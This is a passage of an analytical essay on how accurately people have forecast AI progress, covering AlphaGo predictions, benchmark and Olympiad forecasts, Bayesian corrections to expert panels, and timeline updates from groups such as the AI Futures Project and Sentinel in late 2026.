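Some of the most accurate forecasts came from people building the winning system. Hassabis apparently told an audience in February 2015 that AI would beat top human players at Go by about 2016. Such forecasts don't necessarily mean that people who build AI understand its pace better than outside experts and forecasters do.

But Coulom, Anders Kierulf and AlQuraishi had also written programs for the problem in question, and they all expected slower progress than occurred. The better forecasts came from one team that was about to succeed, and its rivals' forecasts were little better than those of outsiders.

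The simplest explanation is that the developers had private information. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, told IT Brew in *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) that the team spent about two years on the project before the match with Lee. The project therefore began around the time Coulom said "maybe ten years", so he could hardly have taken it into account. Hassabis already had the result he hinted at in October 2015.

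Private information, however, doesn't remove all uncertainty. After the match, Google wrote that AlphaGo had won four of the five games "to everyone's surprise, including ours". Some of that may have been politeness towards Lee, but an OpenAI researcher also said that the 2025 Olympiad result had surprised many of his colleagues.

Builders also have some control over what they are forecasting, so a date such as "by 2016" is partly a plan. Hassabis could assign more people and computers to Go, choose the opponent and delay the challenge until the program was ready. An outsider had to guess whether anyone would make the effort. Even so, Ford missed the date for its own driverless-car programme, and another company solved the Millennium problem that Hassabis had expected DeepMind to solve.

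When progress is public and many companies pursue the same goal, outsiders can forecast well without either advantage. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The previous best had been 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3. The forecasts were 7 points too high on a software repair test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

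The builders' record may also look good because people remember the ones who were right. Suppose ten teams each say they will reach some landmark within two years, and each has an independent 20% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Someone looking back could then usually find a builder who had predicted the landmark on time, even though four out of five such predictions fail on average. Nobody seems to have collected the predictions of all the AI teams, including those that gave up quietly, so we can't tell how realistic this example is.

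Private information clearly gave the winning teams an advantage in forecasting results a few months ahead. There are too few forecasts made several years ahead to separate skill from luck and control over the outcome.

Outsiders can sometimes infer part of what builders know from how the builders act. In February 2016, a user of Good Judgment Open questioned the superforecaster who had given AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning. If DeepMind thought its chances were that poor, the user asked, why had it scheduled the match for March instead of taking another month or two, and why had it offered a $1 million prize? Suppose a team that expected to win was five times as likely to do these things as a team that expected to lose. AlphaGo's odds of winning would then rise from 1:19 (5%) to 5:19 (about 21%). The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

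## How far present forecasts should be corrected

Forecasters underestimated the chances of AI scoring highly on MATH, winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and solving a Millennium problem. If a panel now gives AI a 25% chance of reaching some goal by 2028, should a reader accept that figure, or raise it because earlier panels' estimates were too low?

### The argument for moving forecasts earlier

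In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that forecasters have expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the expert panel LEAP in 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI researchers had underestimated it less. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and they weren't far off. Todd reckons that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

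He includes his own misses, such as his August 2025 prediction that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. If the chance is the same each year, that implies about a 4% probability of a solution by September 2026, or 4.6 bits of surprise.

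Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in the wrong way. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will say 6%, then 8%, then 10%. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 8%, then 16%, then 32%. (The doubling has to stop somewhere, since no score can exceed 100%.)

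Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that correcting forecasts can help. He found out what he had been doing wrong and stopped doing it, rather than just moving all his dates earlier by a fixed amount.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page that argues for acting soon on the dangers of AI, cites the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Experts in the same tournament gave a higher figure, 8.6%. The page doesn't derive a date from the forecast, and says that smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or come tomorrow. The superforecasters' miss is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that such AI is far away, but it doesn't favour any particular early date.

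### Forecasts that ran too fast

The scenario "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had the opposite problem in its first year. It described AI taking over programming at the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent, far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected the best score on a software repair test to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

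Lifland and Kokotajlo then corrected their forecast, as Todd's argument recommends, but their correction made it later. In the scenario, the change from automated programming to superintelligence ran from January to December 2027, which was 1.75 to about 2.75 years after the scenario came out. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the change would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

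In July 2026 the group raised the 65% to about 75% because more data had come in. With that figure, the simple division gives a range of August 2027 to the end of 2028. In November they concluded that much of this would probably happen in 2027. If they are right, February's correction made a good forecast less accurate.

Metaculus users' forecasts have also swung back and forth. In a 2023 Asterisk article, Scott Alexander traced their forecast of when a fairly undemanding version of general AI would arrive. It started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason Alexander could see, before dropping again in spring 2022. Users seem to have overcorrected after underestimating GPT-3, then overcorrected in the other direction.

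These examples, like the missed dates for laundry-folding robots and driverless cars, show that people can also expect too much of AI. The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

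### Alexander's objection

Alexander opposes correcting forecasts in either direction. Some people move every forecast later because they think bad forecasters fall for hype, while others move every forecast earlier because they think bad forecasters are blind to anything new. Each side assumes that only the other is biased, but the forecasters Alexander knew were aware of both dangers and had thought hard about how to allow for them. Alexander expects a reader who changes the forecasters' dates to do even worse, since the reader is replacing the judgement of hundreds of people with a "spur-of-the-moment guess".

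This is a good reason not to assume that forecasters have overlooked an obvious bias, but they can know about a bias and still correct too little for it. One participant in the 2022 tournament warned against underestimating AI again, but the superforecasters' final forecasts for MATH were too low.

In their second year, the Hypermind forecasters were again too low on MMLU but about right on MATH. Alexander's objection would have been correct for one test and wrong for the other, and nobody could have known which before the results came in.

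A reader can also respond to past misses by widening a forecast instead of shifting it. For example, someone unsure whether a problem is easy or hard can keep a median of ten years while giving more probability to both very early and very late dates. This suits someone who has learned that forecasters are often wrong about AI but doesn't know in which direction they will err next.

### What four surprises are worth

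The tournament's AI questions allow a rough estimate of how much the record should change a reader's mind. Domain experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results on the three written tests, and 8.6% to Olympiad gold by 2025. The estimate compares the hypothesis that these probabilities were right and AI happened to do well with the hypothesis that each outcome had a 60% chance. The 60% is only illustrative, and a different number would change the estimate.

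Dividing 60% by the experts' probability shows how strongly each outcome favours the alternative:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 60% | 2.8 |
| MMLU | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 60% | 7.0 |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the alternative. A reader who initially thought the experts' probabilities were ten times as likely to be right as the alternative should now favour the alternative by 6.5 to 1, an 87% chance that it is right.

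But the outcomes probably weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all the written tests and later led to the Olympiad golds. In the extreme case, where one cause drove all four outcomes, together they provide little more evidence than one. The most surprising outcome, the Olympiad gold, favours the alternative by only 7 to 1. On that evidence alone, the same reader would give the alternative a 41% chance.

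One can now return to the panel that gives AI a 25% chance of reaching a goal by 2028. If the alternative is right, assume that the true chance is 60% here as well. The reader should weight the two figures by how likely each hypothesis is:

- With independent outcomes: 0.87 × 60% + 0.13 × 25% = 55%.
- With a single cause: 0.41 × 60% + 0.59 × 25% = 39%.

The same four results could justify raising the 25% by 30 percentage points or by 14, depending on how closely they were connected. The ratios also depend on the choice of 60%. If the alternative had been 40%, they would have been about 13 to 1 for independent outcomes and 5 to 1 for a single cause.

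Even 7 to 1 may be too high. The experts' percentages appear to be the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, so each threshold depends on the result. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would give such a result less than a 60% chance on six questions out of ten, and this calculation would count each of those questions against them. A threshold chosen in advance would be fairer. For MATH, the experts forecast a median score of 80%, so they gave even odds to a higher score. Programs also passed 80%, but with this threshold the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, instead of 2.8.

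For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about 4,200 to 1 if the outcomes were independent and 26 to 1 if they had a single cause. A correction that suits one group of forecasters can therefore be much too large or too small for another.

### Simple rules and group medians

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules on the 38 questions that had known outcomes. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not outperform either rule.

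The institute thinks the choice of questions partly explains this. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that never predicts a nuclear attack will score well until one happens. On AI, continuing the trend would have badly underestimated progress on MATH in 2022, when the record rose from about 7% to 50%. Predicting another jump of that size would have overestimated progress the next year. Todd had the same difficulty in 2025, when he had to decide which of two trends to continue.

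Taking the median of a group's forecasts helped more. It improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, about enough to take a middling participant past five sixths of the others. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. Choosing the right type of forecaster mattered much less, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. (Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.)

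Taking the median of several forecasts helps because one person's error often cancels another's, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. Most people's forecasts on the AI questions were too low, so the median of current forecasts may be too low as well.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risks to trust. But when it compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that participants who were worried about AI were better or worse forecasters than those who thought the danger was small. With only 38 questions, though, a weak connection could have gone unnoticed.

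More of the questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### From benchmarks to jobs, general AI and catastrophe

Most of the recorded underestimates are about tests with clear right answers. In the Open Philanthropy review of Metaculus forecasts, users had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much computing power and too many papers, and the difference was too large to be chance. The researcher thought this might mean that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. But he had doubts, partly because most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

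Raising all AI forecasts by the same amount would have improved those about benchmarks and revenue but made those about jobs and GDP worse. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. Over the same period, AI companies earned more revenue than most people had forecast. A benchmark score can jump on the day a company releases a new model, but before the model can replace a worker, an employer has to buy it, reorganise the work around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

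General AI raises another problem because it needs many abilities at once. Suppose a system needs five abilities to do a typical office job without help, and forecasters expect all five in 2032. If four arrive in 2028 and the fifth in 2032, the forecasters were four years too late on four of the abilities but right about the job. Their record on the early abilities is therefore little help in predicting when the last one will arrive. But if AI becomes good at AI research, it may help people build the missing abilities sooner.

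Forecasts of catastrophe resemble benchmark forecasts even less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. On average, experts had given the four tournament outcomes a 24.6% chance. Raising that to the 60% in the example multiplies the odds by 4.6, and the same correction would raise the 2% forecast to 8.6%.

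But the chance of a catastrophe depends on safeguards, governments and how the systems behave, as well as on their capabilities. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but it might also lead governments to act sooner. MATH scores can't show which effect is larger.

### Three positions from November 2026

Whether a forecast needs correcting depends on what the forecasters knew. The researchers who said 2054 in December 2024 hadn't seen the Olympiad golds or the mathematical results of 2026, so anyone who still uses their date should move it earlier. People who published forecasts in November 2026 had already seen these results, so their dates don't need the same correction.

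#### The AI Futures Project

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

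The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR studied the company for eleven weeks and estimated that its internal models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

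Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance, equivalent to more than 4.6 bits of surprise. The surprise came soon after Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

They responded by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding a condition about the speed-up in May made the date later. Several simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Many of these methods extend recent trends that reflect the same burst of progress, so the methods don't count as independent confirmation.

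The group already corrected for having underestimated AI when it discarded the futures in which AI progressed too slowly. If a reader takes "probably" in the new forecast to mean 60% and then multiplies the odds by 4.6 because forecasters usually underestimate AI, the result is 87%. That figure corrects for the same underestimation twice, once in the group's forecast and once in the reader's adjustment.

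The group may react too slowly to news, but its recent updates are weak evidence for moving its dates again. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier next time. After moving its dates later around the start of the year, the group moved them earlier three times in a row. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August and November updates moved dates earlier again. But three moves in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time.

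There are also reasons to move present forecasts later. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, according to 凤凰网. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5. The 80% is a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR's index also consists mostly of tests with checkable answers, on which forecasts have most often been too low.

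Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the people who moved their forecast dates after METR's report were right to do so, but that many were only now reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, their new forecasts include an overdue correction. He also worried that some people were going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

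#### Sentinel

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article is about AI speeding up AI research, the same development that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. Sentinel probably responded to much of the same evidence, so the two forecasts support each other less than independent ones would.

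The move was already a large correction. If both dates refer to the middle of the year, it cut the remaining wait by two thirds, from about four and a half years to one and a half. A reader who still had the old date in mind would have good reason to move it earlier. But cutting the new wait by another two thirds, to the middle of 2027, would require evidence that Sentinel hadn't already used.

#### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

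Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit its effects. Two of them had set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They already accept the main lesson of the benchmark record, that AI's abilities can improve fast, and they give no date for general AI that could be moved earlier.

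Their claim about slow effects needs different evidence, which is mixed so far. AI has not had a large effect on jobs or GDP, which fits their view, but revenue from AI has grown faster than expected, which is harder to reconcile with it. "AI 2027" projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. However, companies can spend a lot on AI before they change how they work, so revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effect on society.

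Kapoor and colleagues disagree more directly with the AI Futures Project about research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, which a superhuman AI researcher would have to do well, and expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers. The forecasting misses on MATH and the Olympiad don't settle the disagreement, since both had clear rules for a correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers within a few months, that will be a much better reason to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 than any general tendency of forecasters to underestimate AI.
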